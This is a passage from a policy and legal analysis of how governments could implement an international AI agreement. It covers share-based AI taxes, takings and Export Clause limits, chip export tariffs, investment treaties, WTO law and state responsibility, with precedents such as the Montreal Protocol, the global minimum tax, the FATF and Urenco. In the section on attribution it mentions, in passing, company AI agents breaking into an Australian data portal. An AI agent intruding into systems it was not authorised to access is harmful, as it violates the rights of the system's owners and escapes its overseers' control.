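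Bearer-Friend and Polcz quote three tests from Glogower's *The Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power* (2024). A charge looks more like a taking if it falls on one person instead of a broad group, if it applies to a particular piece of property, or if the government earmarks it for a specific purpose. The bill resembles a tax in covering every company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts. But it demands one kind of property and puts it in a dedicated fund, which makes it look more like a taking, though the fund's payments would go to the whole population. The outcome is hard to predict, but the bill is clearly more exposed to a takings challenge than a cash tax of the same value. If the government lost, it would owe the owners fair market value. Supporters put the half at about $7 trillion, so in practice the ruling would end the plan.

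The other objection is that the bill imposes a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Suppose two states have equal populations, but residents of one own a hundred times as much AI stock. Each state would have to contribute the same total, so the tax rate would have to be a hundred times as high in the state with less stock. No modern Congress would pass such a tax. The bill's drafters therefore called theirs an excise, a tax on an activity, which only has to be uniform across the country.

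There is support for reading the categories that way. *Taxation and the Constitution, Reconsidered* finds that courts have tended to interpret "excise" broadly and "direct tax" narrowly, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a corporate income tax as an excise on doing business as a corporation. However, Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax resembles a property tax in its economic effect. Brooks and Gamage, in *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, see "real uncertainty" about how the Court would rule on wealth taxes. Glogower dislikes the modern Court's approach but says the direct-tax rule has become the most important limit on Congress's power to tax.

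A cash excise on computation or AI sales would avoid most of these problems. So would a stake that a company voluntarily agreed to, because an owner who consents has little basis for a Fifth Amendment claim. But officials may lack the authority to make such a deal. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, argues that Congress would have to establish a sovereign wealth fund before the government could accept even donated shares. The Trump administration has taken stakes in other industries without such a fund, according to the libertarian Cato Institute. A Senate defence bill would give the Pentagon express authority to buy stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.

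Consent is also doubtful if the government demands shares in return for a licence. In disputes over building permits, the Supreme Court requires the government's demands to relate to the harm a project would cause and to be roughly proportional to it. It is an open question whether that rule applies to AI licences. If it does, a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities would probably satisfy it, but a demand for a tenth of the company would be much harder to justify.

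In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) argues that public ownership is valuable mainly for the control it gives, and recommends a golden share, a special share that carries control rights. He notes that AI companies rarely pay dividends, so a fund that wanted cash would have to keep selling its holding. A golden share avoids that problem, but imposing one without consent would raise the takings question again, since control is one of the rights of ownership.

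### Is a cut of chip revenue a tax on exports?

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids both Congress and the president from imposing any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from any state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exports because they burden the act of exporting, but it has allowed a general income tax on a company that mostly exports. The government may also charge a user fee if it matches the cost of a service the exporter receives.

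The Trump administration has tried two ways of taking a share of chip sales to China. One, in August 2025, was to ask for 15 per cent of revenue in return for licences. A law professor quoted by Fortune (2025) said that this clearly wasn't a user fee and that he could only call it a tax. But *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the government had a defence, because many of the chips are made in Taiwan and shipped from there, and so are not exported "from" an American state.

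Since January 2026 the charge has been a 25 per cent import tariff. Chips bound for China must first enter the United States for laboratory testing, and the tariff is due when they arrive. *How the Trump Administration Found a Constitutional Workaround* (Fritz, 2026) argues that this arrangement achieves what the Constitution forbids. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) observes that the arrangement also weakens the Taiwan defence, because the chips now leave for China from the United States.

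The Congressional Research Service gave arguments for and against the tariff's legality and didn't choose between them. In the government's favour, the tariff applies to imports, might catch some chips for domestic use, and would not apply to chips made in America and sold to China. Against the tariff, the exemptions for domestic use are so broad that it may apply only to chips headed abroad, and those chips enter the country only because the testing rule requires it. The case against the tariff looks stronger, because the Court has forbidden charges on goods "because of their intended exportation", which fairly describes this tariff.

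Two statutes raise further legal problems. The export-control law bans any fee "in connection with" a licence application, though no court appears to have interpreted those words. Section 232, the tariff law, lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security, but this tariff seems meant to raise money from exports. Congress could amend both statutes, but it couldn't authorise a tax that breaches the Export Clause.

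Even so, the arrangement may survive because nobody challenges it in court. Chip companies may be reluctant to sue because they might lose their licences even if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in January 2026, but only for access to company records. Dong lists others who could show an injury, including rival AI developers, cloud providers and states that lose corporate tax revenue.

Under an international agreement, the United States could fairly easily use chip access to reward restraint, but would have trouble using chip exports to finance an inspectorate. A rule that buyers must accept safety inspections raises no Export Clause problem, because it isn't a tax. A charge on exports, however, has to qualify as a user fee. Suppose it costs $2 million to test a shipment of chips worth $1 billion. A $2 million charge is probably a lawful user fee if Congress lifts the fee ban. A 25 per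 cent charge would raise $250 million, or 125 times the cost of the service, which is too much to qualify.

### Foreign shareholders and expropriation

Frontier developers have foreign shareholders, some of whom have rights under investment treaties. Under a typical treaty, a state may expropriate a foreign investor's property only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and with full compensation. The investor can usually bring a claim before international arbitrators instead of the state's own courts.

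Expropriation is direct when the state takes title to the property, and indirect when the investor keeps title but loses nearly all the value or control. Under American treaties since 2004, arbitrators must weigh the measure's economic impact, the investor's reasonable expectations and the character of the measure. Non-discriminatory rules to protect public health or safety will rarely count as expropriation under these treaties.

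A tax paid in newly issued shares fits neither category well. If an investor owns 10 million of a company's 100 million shares and the company issues another 100 million to a public fund, the investor keeps all its shares but its stake falls from 10 per cent to 5. The state would argue that it took no title and left the investor half the value. In *Burlington v. Ecuador* (2012), arbitrators held that a levy of up to 99 per cent on windfall oil revenue did not expropriate the investor, though Ecuador's later takeover of the oil fields did. The investor would reply that the share tax, unlike a levy on revenue, transfers ownership by law. The investor's argument seems stronger, but no well-known award settles the question.

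Most investment treaties also have an exception for taxes. Under the American model treaty, most duties, such as the duty to treat investors fairly, do not apply to tax measures, but the rule on expropriation does. An investor who wants to bring an expropriation claim against a tax must first refer it to the tax authorities of both countries. If they agree within 180 days that the tax is not an expropriation, the claim ends. Two friendly governments could therefore protect a jointly planned AI tax from arbitration. But calling a measure a tax does not always protect it. In the Yukos cases, arbitrators decided in 2014 that Russia had used tax demands to destroy an oil company, refused to apply the tax exception, and awarded the shareholders about $50 billion.

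Protection also depends on where the investor comes from. The United States has a trade agreement with Singapore that lets investors bring claims, so Singapore's fund GIC, an investor in Anthropic, might use it. The United States has no comparable treaty with China or the United Arab Emirates. SoftBank, a large Japanese shareholder in OpenAI, would need the Japanese government to take up its case under a 1953 treaty.

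Licences and training limits carry less legal risk than stakes in AI firms. In 2016 arbitrators rejected Philip Morris's claim that Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets had expropriated its brands, because Uruguay had adopted the rules in good faith to protect public health. A state could defend a cap on training runs on similar grounds if the cap applied equally to domestic and foreign owners and rested on an international agreement.

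### Export restrictions, security and subsidies in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's (WTO) main treaty on goods, prohibits export bans, quotas and restrictive licences but generally allows export taxes. US law is nearly the opposite, since the government can restrict chip exports but the Constitution bars it from taxing them. The GATT also requires members to treat each other equally, so a group of countries that sold chips only to countries with safety inspections would need an exception.

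The most obvious exception is the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT. It covers action that a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in listed circumstances, which include trade that supplies a military establishment, even indirectly, and an "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each state judges for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It held that a panel can decide whether an emergency exists, and that the state's measures must have some plausible connection with it. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs.

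Under the GATT's security exception, controls on chips with military uses are easier to defend than tariffs on steel, but a rule meant to stop companies from losing control of civilian AI fits the exception's listed circumstances less neatly. The general exception for measures "necessary to protect human life or health" may suit such a rule better. That exception forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries, and a clause restricting chip sales to non-parties could meet this condition if any state that accepted the same inspections could buy the chips. The GATT also exempts action taken under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so a Security Council resolution would be the safest legal basis, though China or the United States could veto it.

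Trade law constrains governments less in practice than on paper. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing. China filed a complaint about American chip controls in December 2022, and no panel had ruled on it by the end of 2025. Trade law is therefore unlikely to stop the United States or China, though smaller states could cite it when they refuse to join a club.

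Under the WTO's subsidy agreement, a government's purchase of shares in a company is a subsidy if it gives the company better terms than private investors would. Buying shares at the market price is therefore not a subsidy, and neither is taking them without payment. Public ownership alone also does not make a company's own dealings government subsidies. In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body decided that even a majority state-owned firm counts as a "public body" only if it has governmental authority, an interpretation the United States rejects. The agreement covers only goods, so it could apply to a chipmaker but not to a developer that sells access to a model over the internet.

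### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A company's home state isn't automatically responsible if the company breaks a limit that states have agreed on. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, of bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and of private actors that follow its instructions or act under its direction or control, as well as for any conduct that it later adopts as its own.

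International law sets a demanding test of control for attributing a private group's conduct to a state. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not attribute all of their abuses to it, because that would have required effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The International Law Commission's commentary says that state ownership alone does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state. The conduct is attributable if the state uses its ownership to bring about that particular result.

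Owning a stake in a company, even a majority stake, therefore doesn't by itself make the company's acts the government's. If a government had owned 10 per cent of OpenAI when the company's agents broke into the Australian data portal, the intrusion still wouldn't have been that government's act. It could have been if the government's directors had ordered the operation.

A stake matters more for the state's separate duty to prevent harm. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. Some governments, including Britain and Israel, doubt that this duty already applies in full to cyber operations. Where it does apply, a state's responsibility depends largely on what its government knew and could have done. A board seat provides knowledge and a golden share provides the means to act, so a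 government with both, like a licensing authority, will find it harder to plead ignorance or lack of power.

Private lawsuits are a smaller worry for a government that owns part of a company. Avi-Yonah notes that shareholders are generally not liable for a company's wrongs, and that governments are immune from many suits, though not from all claims about commercial activity. He thinks the greater danger is political, because voters may blame the government for failing to stop harm caused by a company it partly owned.

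States can also write a stricter rule into the agreement. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state bears international responsibility for what its private companies do in space and must authorise and supervise them. A similar clause for large training runs would make the state responsible for a company's breach regardless of who owned the company, and would practically require some form of licensing.

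### How the United States could join an agreement

The president can make a treaty with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. That is 67 votes if everyone attends, more than either party has held for half a century. Congress can instead approve an agreement by statute, as it did for the WTO. This takes a majority in each house, though the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate. Most arms control agreements have gone through the Senate as treaties, but in 1972 both houses approved the first limits on American and Soviet nuclear missile launchers by joint resolution.

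An executive agreement binds the country internationally without a vote if the president has the necessary power under the Constitution or an existing statute. A 1961 law limits such agreements on military AI by forbidding the executive to commit the country to significant cuts in its forces or armaments without a treaty or further legislation. A political commitment like the Shenzhen understanding probably falls outside that law, since it creates no legal obligation.

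All of these routes still require domestic law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty is not automatically enforceable in American courts, and new taxes, spending and criminal penalties need an act of Congress in any case. A treaty also cannot override the Constitution (*Reid v. Covert*, 1957). If an agreement required an export tax, the Export Clause would block the tax even if 67 senators voted for the agreement.

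| Route | New taxes or taxes paid in shares | Licensing of training or release | Export conditions | How a later government could leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Separate act of Congress | Separate act in most cases | Mostly existing powers | Presidents have withdrawn alone; domestic acts remain |
| Agreement approved by statute | Same act can include them | Same act can include it | Same act can fix or limit them | Lawyers dispute whether the president can withdraw alone; domestic rules need repeal |
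| Executive agreement | Separate act | Separate act, unless an existing law covers it | Existing powers | Next president can end it |
| Political commitment | Separate act | Separate act, unless an existing law covers it | Existing powers | Any government can drop it at once |

Export conditions are the easiest measure to adopt and the easiest to reverse. The June 2026 order that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models lasted 18 days, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*, and needed no legislation. Reporting duties can be just as easy to reverse. President Biden's 2023 order used a defence-production law to make companies report very large training runs, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

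A general licensing system would need a statute, and so would a pause on data-centre construction, such as the one in the proposed AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Licences for publishing a model could also face a free-speech challenge. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that licensing the publication of encryption source code violated free speech, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

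Whether a government stake in an AI firm lasts depends on how the government acquired it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* argues that this administration or the next could unwind a stake that rests on a contract, with no public say, whereas a legislated tax would last. Repealing the tax would take a vote of both houses and usually the president's signature. The fund's independence under the Sanders bill is less secure. The president could remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has become increasingly hostile to such limits. Without them, a ring-fenced fund would answer to the same president who negotiates the international agreement and oversees the regulators.

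The most durable option is probably a single statute that approves the agreement and contains the domestic rules. A president who left the agreement would still have a legal duty to enforce the rules until Congress repealed them, though he could enforce them half-heartedly. Congress could also let the rules lapse if other countries stopped complying, which would make the statute easier to pass but less reliable as a promise.

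### The European Union and China

An agreement could use the European Union's existing AI Act, which applies directly in all member states and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Sanders bill uses the same number to define the AI services it covers. EU-wide taxes would be much harder to adopt, because they generally need the consent of every member state. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down several national golden shares for obstructing the free movement of capital. The Council of member governments decides whether the EU joins an international agreement, usually with the European Parliament's consent, and the agreement then binds the EU's institutions and member states. National security remains each state's responsibility, so an agreement that covered military AI would probably need each state to sign separately.

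China's government faces fewer legal obstacles at home. Public venture funds have invested in AI companies for over a decade, and the Congressional Research Service notes that these investments often carry decision-making rights. Since 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The standing committee of the national legislature ratifies important treaties, and no Chinese court can strike down a statute as unconstitutional. Beijing could therefore implement an agreement through a licence, a tax or a stake in a company faster than Washington could, but it could also drop the measure just as fast. A foreign government that doubted China's compliance couldn't rely on a Chinese court to enforce the rule, so it would need its own way to check.

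## What comparable regimes in other fields achieved

The models and legal rules above do not show what governments do after tying a national measure to an international rule. Governments have decades of experience with this in other fields. They limit production under the ozone treaty, tax companies under the global minimum tax, and license and supervise firms under the rules against money laundering. Two further cases, a uranium company and the state tobacco monopolies, involve governments as both owners and regulators.

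### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits how much of these and similar chemicals each country may produce and consume, but lets each government choose how to meet its limits. The United States gave its CFC producers and importers allowances based on what they had made or imported in 1986. These allowances worked as licences, and companies could trade them. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the original timetable required developed countries to cut to 20 per cent below their 1986 level by 1994 and 50 per cent below it by 1998. A country that had consumed 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could therefore issue allowances for 80,000 tonnes, and later for 50,000.

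Congress added a tax in 1990, which started at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs and rose steeply. The allowances had raised the price of CFCs by making them scarce, and the tax took some of the windfall producers would otherwise have kept. The allowances guaranteed the cut, while the tax raised money and encouraged users to switch sooner.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade as well as setting targets. The treaty text, in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), has a separate control article for each group of chemicals, because the parties kept adding new ones, followed by an article on trade with non-parties. That article, reproduced in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required every party to ban imports of the first listed chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Parties also had to discourage exports of the technology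 for making the chemicals, and could give no new subsidies or export credits for it. The Centre for Public Impact says the trade limits were meant to stop factories from relocating, which is the same leakage problem discussed earlier.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, but with an exemption that would be important for any AI version of this club model. A state outside the Protocol could keep trading if a meeting of the parties found that it complied in full with the controls and had supplied the data to prove it. A government that disliked the treaty for political reasons could therefore still avoid the penalty by complying. In 1997 the parties also agreed that each of them must license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, which turned a national measure many countries had chosen into an international duty.

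Some governments missed their targets. Russia and several of its neighbours announced in 1995 that they couldn't stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline for developed countries. The other parties limited Russia's exports and offered money, and donors paid to close the Russian factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. The 1997 amendment, as published by the University of Oregon, made part of this response a general rule by requiring any party that cannot end production on time to ban exports of its used and recycled stocks. The International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* also describes a procedure for suspending or excluding a party, but in practice the parties have preferred deadlines and assistance.

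A more troubling breach came to light in 2018, when atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported production close to zero. Scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected and closed factories, and emissions had fallen back by 2019 without anyone imposing sanctions. China already had a national ban, a licensing system and a duty to report, but illegal production went undetected, or local officials tolerated it, until outside scientists measured the emissions.

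The Protocol has been unusually successful for an international treaty. According to the WTO, it entered into force in January 1989 and achieved universal ratification in 2009. It now has 198 parties. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls, and emissions of CFC-11 fell from roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 52,000 in 2019, much of it from leaks in old foam and equipment. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by the 2060s over Antarctica. The trade clause probably encouraged countries to join. South Korea, which exported goods containing CFCs, is the usual example of a country that joined partly because of it. A dedicated fund also helped, giving developing countries more than $4 billion to switch to alternatives, and they had an extra ten years to do so.

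It is much less clear that the same method would work for AI. A US government analysis from the 1980s, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later used to compare the ozone and climate treaties, estimated that cutting CFCs unilaterally would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits and cost it $21 billion. The United States would have wanted the cuts even if no other country made any, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. Substitutes for CFCs also became available quickly, and the largest producers expected to sell them. AI firms that hold back have no such substitute to sell, and a government that fears its rival doesn't see a pause as a gain in itself. CFC emissions can also be detected by sampling the air from a neighbouring country, whereas a training run leaves no such trace.

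The comparison is closer on supply, because non-parties needed what the parties made, and today's most advanced AI chips also come from a handful of companies in a few countries. A trade clause would lose its force once a large non-party could make good enough chips itself.

### The global minimum tax

The minimum tax solves a different problem, which is that a country may decline to act. The national instrument is a top-up tax on multinational groups with revenue above €750 million a year. It brings their effective tax rate up to 15 per cent in each country where they operate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, hosted the talks that produced the agreement in 2021. The agreement is a political commitment with very detailed model rules, which each government has to enact in its own tax law.

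The OECD's *Pillar Two Model Rules in a Nutshell* defines the top-up as the gap between the effective rate in a country and 15 per cent. Suppose a group headquartered in country A earns a profit of 100 in country B, which taxes it at 9 per cent. B collects 9, which leaves 6 to reach the minimum of 15. (The real rules first exclude some profit linked to staff and physical assets.) *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, sets out the order of priority that determines who gets the 6.

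| Laws in force | Who collects the 6 |
|---|---|
| B has a domestic top-up tax | B |
| B has none, but A taxes the foreign profits of its own groups up to the minimum | A |
| Neither acts, but other countries where the group operates have the backstop rule | Those countries, in shares based on the group's staff and assets there |
| None of these | Nobody |

A low-tax country therefore can't attract the group by leaving the 6 uncollected, because another country will collect it. Its best response is to collect the money itself. By January 2026, 46 jurisdictions had adopted a domestic top-up tax, including most of the low-tax and zero-tax ones. They only needed to believe that other countries would apply their own rules, whether or not they cared about tax fairness. The arrangement is therefore self-enforcing, without trade penalties or a court.

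The global minimum tax held up less well against the United States, the country with the most multinationals. President Trump declared in January 2025 that the deal had no force there, and Congress drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the backstop rule to American groups. According to Bruegel, the threat ended only after France and Germany agreed to American requests in June 2025. This led to the "side-by-side" package of January 2026, which all 147 participating jurisdictions accepted. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) lists its five parts, which include simpler paperwork, more room for certain tax incentives, and a later review of whether competition is still fair.

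The package exempts groups whose home country has an eligible minimum tax of its own. Only the United States qualified on the day of publication, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). For financial years starting in 2026 or later, American groups are exempt from both the rule that the headquarters country applies and the backstop, but they still pay domestic top-up taxes, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). The European Commission has made the same point about American companies in the EU (Hoekstra, 2026).

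The American tax is weaker mainly because of averaging. According to the FACT Coalition, a campaign group on financial transparency, it is calculated on a company's combined foreign profits, while the global standard applies to each country separately. For example, an American group that earns 100 in B, taxed at 9 per cent, and 100 in a third country, taxed at 25 per cent, pays 34 in total. Its average rate is 17 per cent, above the American minimum of about 14, so it owes no American top-up. B can still collect the 6 needed to reach the global minimum of 15 per cent if it has a domestic top-up tax, but otherwise nobody does.

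The arrangement remained unsettled in the autumn of 2026. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026) reports that the participating jurisdictions published a framework in September for peer review of each country's law, to replace the self-assessment used until then. Belgium had not yet written the American exemption into its law. An American business group is challenging the backstop rule there, arguing that a Belgian company can owe tax on profits made abroad by another company that it doesn't control. Mondaq's *Belgian Constitutional Court Allows Landmark UTPR Case (Pillar Two) To Continue* (2026), written by the challenger's lawyers, reports that Belgium's Constitutional Court let the case continue on 24 September, so the EU's Court of Justice can now rule on whether the backstop is lawful.

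The global minimum tax had modest and fairly well measured results in its first year. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* (Contreras, Hugger and Zawisza, 2026) compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it, before and after the tax took effect in 2024. Those above it paid higher effective rates, and the OECD (2026) says the study found no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. Leigh Thomas of Reuters reported revenue of €79 billion to €109 billion, or 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of the world's corporate income tax. The OECD (2024) had projected an eventual $155–192 billion a year.

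In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, Michel (2026), a tax specialist at the Cato Institute, interprets the same data as evidence of failure. He argues, fairly, that a year is too short to detect lost investment. He also points out that effective rates rose most for groups whose home country taxed their foreign profits, and concludes that countries could have achieved a similar result with national taxes and no global system. The first-year figures don't establish this, because the backstop rule had hardly begun to apply anywhere in 2024 and its effect can't yet be seen in them. They also don't capture that many low-tax countries adopted a tax because others were about to collect the money. A comparison of companies close to the threshold also provides little evidence about the very largest groups.

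The tax approach is harder to apply to AI because another country can collect missing tax later at no loss, but can't make up for a missing safety test after the harm has happened. A partial equivalent exists for released models. If a developer's home state didn't test a model, the countries where the developer wanted to sell it could require a test and charge for it, which would give the home state a reason to test the model itself. No similar measure would reach a model that the developer trained and used only in-house. The American exemption is the more direct warning, because most of the companies that an AI agreement would cover are American. The United States has already shown that the country with the most companies covered by a regime can negotiate an exemption from its core rules after others have legislated.

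### The Financial Action Task Force

The Group of Seven and a few other governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. A government that follows the standards licenses or registers banks and money-transfer firms, inspects them, and requires them to report suspicious transactions. The standards aren't binding under international law, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them, directly or through regional bodies.

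Peer review links national law to the international standard. Officials from other countries visit, read the statutes, interview supervisors and bankers, and grade both the laws and how well they work. It is the best-developed example of jurisdictional certification, an international finding that a state's rules and their enforcement are good enough. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, reports that the current round of reviews began in late 2025, will take almost six years, and puts more weight than before on whether the rules work in practice.

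The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publicly lists countries with serious gaps in their controls against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its grey list names countries that have agreed a plan to fix the problems, and its black list names those that aren't cooperating. The FATF calls on other governments to apply extra checks and countermeasures to blacklisted countries. Grey-listing carries no formal restrictions, but it puts pressure on a country because foreign banks fear penalties from their own regulators and find it cheaper to drop customers there than to check them. South Africa, a typical case, changed several laws in late 2022 to avoid the grey list, was added anyway in February 2023, and was removed in October 2025 after further reforms.

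Economists disagree about how much this costs a country:

| Study | What it measured | Effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | Share of offshore banking, 38 tax havens | Little systematic effect |
| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Number of cross-border payments received | Down 7–10 per cent |
| Kida and Paetzold (2021) | Capital inflows, 89 mostly emerging and developing countries | Down 7.6 per cent of GDP |
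| Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) | Banking and capital inflows | Down 1.3–2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP |

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, also measured flows against quarterly GDP, so its estimate can be compared with the newest one, from Lagarda and Verastegui. For a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, the 2021 estimate means a loss of $1.9 billion in inflows, while Lagarda and Verastegui's means a loss of between $325 million and $650 million. Part of the gap arises because investors can see a listing coming during the review, and Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the additional effect of the formal announcement. Their lower range is probably the safer guide to the effect of the listing itself. The higher figure may be closer to the cost of the whole episode, but it may also include some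 damage from the weak institutions that got the country listed. After delisting, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned.

Pressure of this kind does change laws. By the FATF's own count, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions in 2022, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier. Nobody has shown that this pressure has reduced money laundering by a comparable amount. Lagarda and Verastegui say their results concern pressure in formal financial channels, not the amount of crime. Kida and Paetzold found signs that a little of the missing money had moved into informal channels. A licensing regime can apparently become universal on paper, and impose real costs on countries that fall behind, without anyone having shown after more than thirty years whether it reduces the harm it targets.

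The pressure is also uneven. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and capital. The FATF gave the United States failing grades on several standards in 2016, including those for lawyers and for information on who owns companies, but never listed it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not listed the country by the end of 2025. Under new criteria from 2024, the FATF focuses more on richer countries with large financial sectors, which might make the pressure somewhat less uneven.

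Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, named the FATF, along with the UN's aviation and nuclear agencies, as a model for a body that would set AI standards and perhaps monitor compliance. They doubted that adequate monitoring would be feasible across major geopolitical divides, and the FATF's record with Russia supports that doubt. An AI list would need companies to enforce it, as banks do for the FATF. Cloud companies and chip suppliers are the most likely candidates because they could refuse customers in a listed country, though they would do so only if their own regulators punished them for being careless. Listing would probably work on a small country that wanted to host data centres, but it would have little force against the United States or China. Listing and delisting a country also takes years, which is slow for a field in which new models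 appear every few months.

### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Urenco is the clearest precedent for combining public shareholdings with a treaty over a dangerous technology. The company enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors need. The same centrifuges can produce material for bombs. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop the technology together, and Urenco was founded in 1971.

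The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company. Two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, own the last third, so the German government has no shares. But all three governments have one vote each on the treaty's Joint Committee, which decides unanimously, so any of them can block a decision. The committee rules on safeguards, on which information is secret and who may see it, on transfers of the technology, on exports that raise proliferation concerns, and on changes of ownership, but it doesn't run the business. Germany has had this veto for half a century without owning shares, which suggests that power over sensitive decisions comes from the treaty and that the shareholdings mainly add dividends and board seats.

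The treaty restricts what the owners can do with their shares. The British government announced plans to sell its stake in 2013, but it needed an arrangement that satisfied its partners on security, and the sale never happened. A public stake tied to a treaty is harder to unwind than one that rests on a contract with the company. The veto has also caused delays. In the late 1970s the three partners quarrelled over a sale to Brazil because the Dutch parliament wanted stricter control of the plutonium that Brazilian reactors would produce.

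The worst breach happened early and came from a subcontractor's employee, not from a government breaking its word. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in 1972 at a Dutch engineering laboratory subcontracted to the Dutch partner in Urenco. His employer asked him to help translate German centrifuge documents, which gave him access to some of the most advanced designs in the programme. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with drawings and lists of suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not properly received the summons. By then Pakistan had a working enrichment plant. The country tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

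Urenco's results are very mixed. No one is known to have diverted uranium from its plants to a weapon, and the company now has roughly 30 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity. Urenco's founding treaty has outlasted the Cold War, and its parties have extended similar terms to the United States and France. But the programme also led to one of the most damaging leaks in the history of nuclear proliferation. Public ownership and a committee of three governments didn't prevent it, because the weakness was in a subcontractor's office that shareholders and diplomats wouldn't normally see. Ordinary vetting and document control should have applied there. Inspectors with the power to enforce a licence might have seen the office, though the Netherlands already had security rules and they failed.

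AI developers are a harder case. Khan's drawings saved Pakistan years, but it still had to buy or make thousands of precision parts, and it took most of a decade to produce material for a bomb. A thief who copies the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces) has a working system as soon as he has enough chips to run it. Urenco's founders were also three allies that started a joint programme before any of them had a large private industry to protect. Proposals modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation regime need an arrangement that works between rivals, and no company comparable to Urenco has had both Russian and American shareholders.

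### State tobacco companies and the WHO convention

Tobacco is the best test of whether owning a company makes a government regulate it more gently. State-owned firms make about 40 per cent of the world's cigarettes. The largest by far is China's monopoly, which is effectively the same organisation as its regulator. Japan's finance ministry must by law keep a third of Japan Tobacco. Thailand's finance ministry owns the country's only major cigarette manufacturer.

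The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control has been in force since 2005 and has 183 parties. It requires measures such as health warnings, advertising bans and smoke-free public places. Article 5.3 requires parties to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines from 2008, governments that own a tobacco company should treat it like any other, separate the officials who manage it from those who make health policy, and keep its representatives off their delegations to the convention's meetings. The argument for a ring-fenced fund for AI shares is very similar.

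The convention has almost no means of responding to a breach. Parties file reports, and other parties and campaigners read them. China's tobacco monopoly took part in the body that coordinated China's implementation of the convention. This is roughly what the guidelines warn against, but China faced no penalty. Chinese cigarette packets still carry text warnings instead of pictures. A campaigners' index of industry interference regularly ranks Japan among the worst performers. Switzerland, which has no state tobacco company but hosts the offices of several multinationals, does about as badly.

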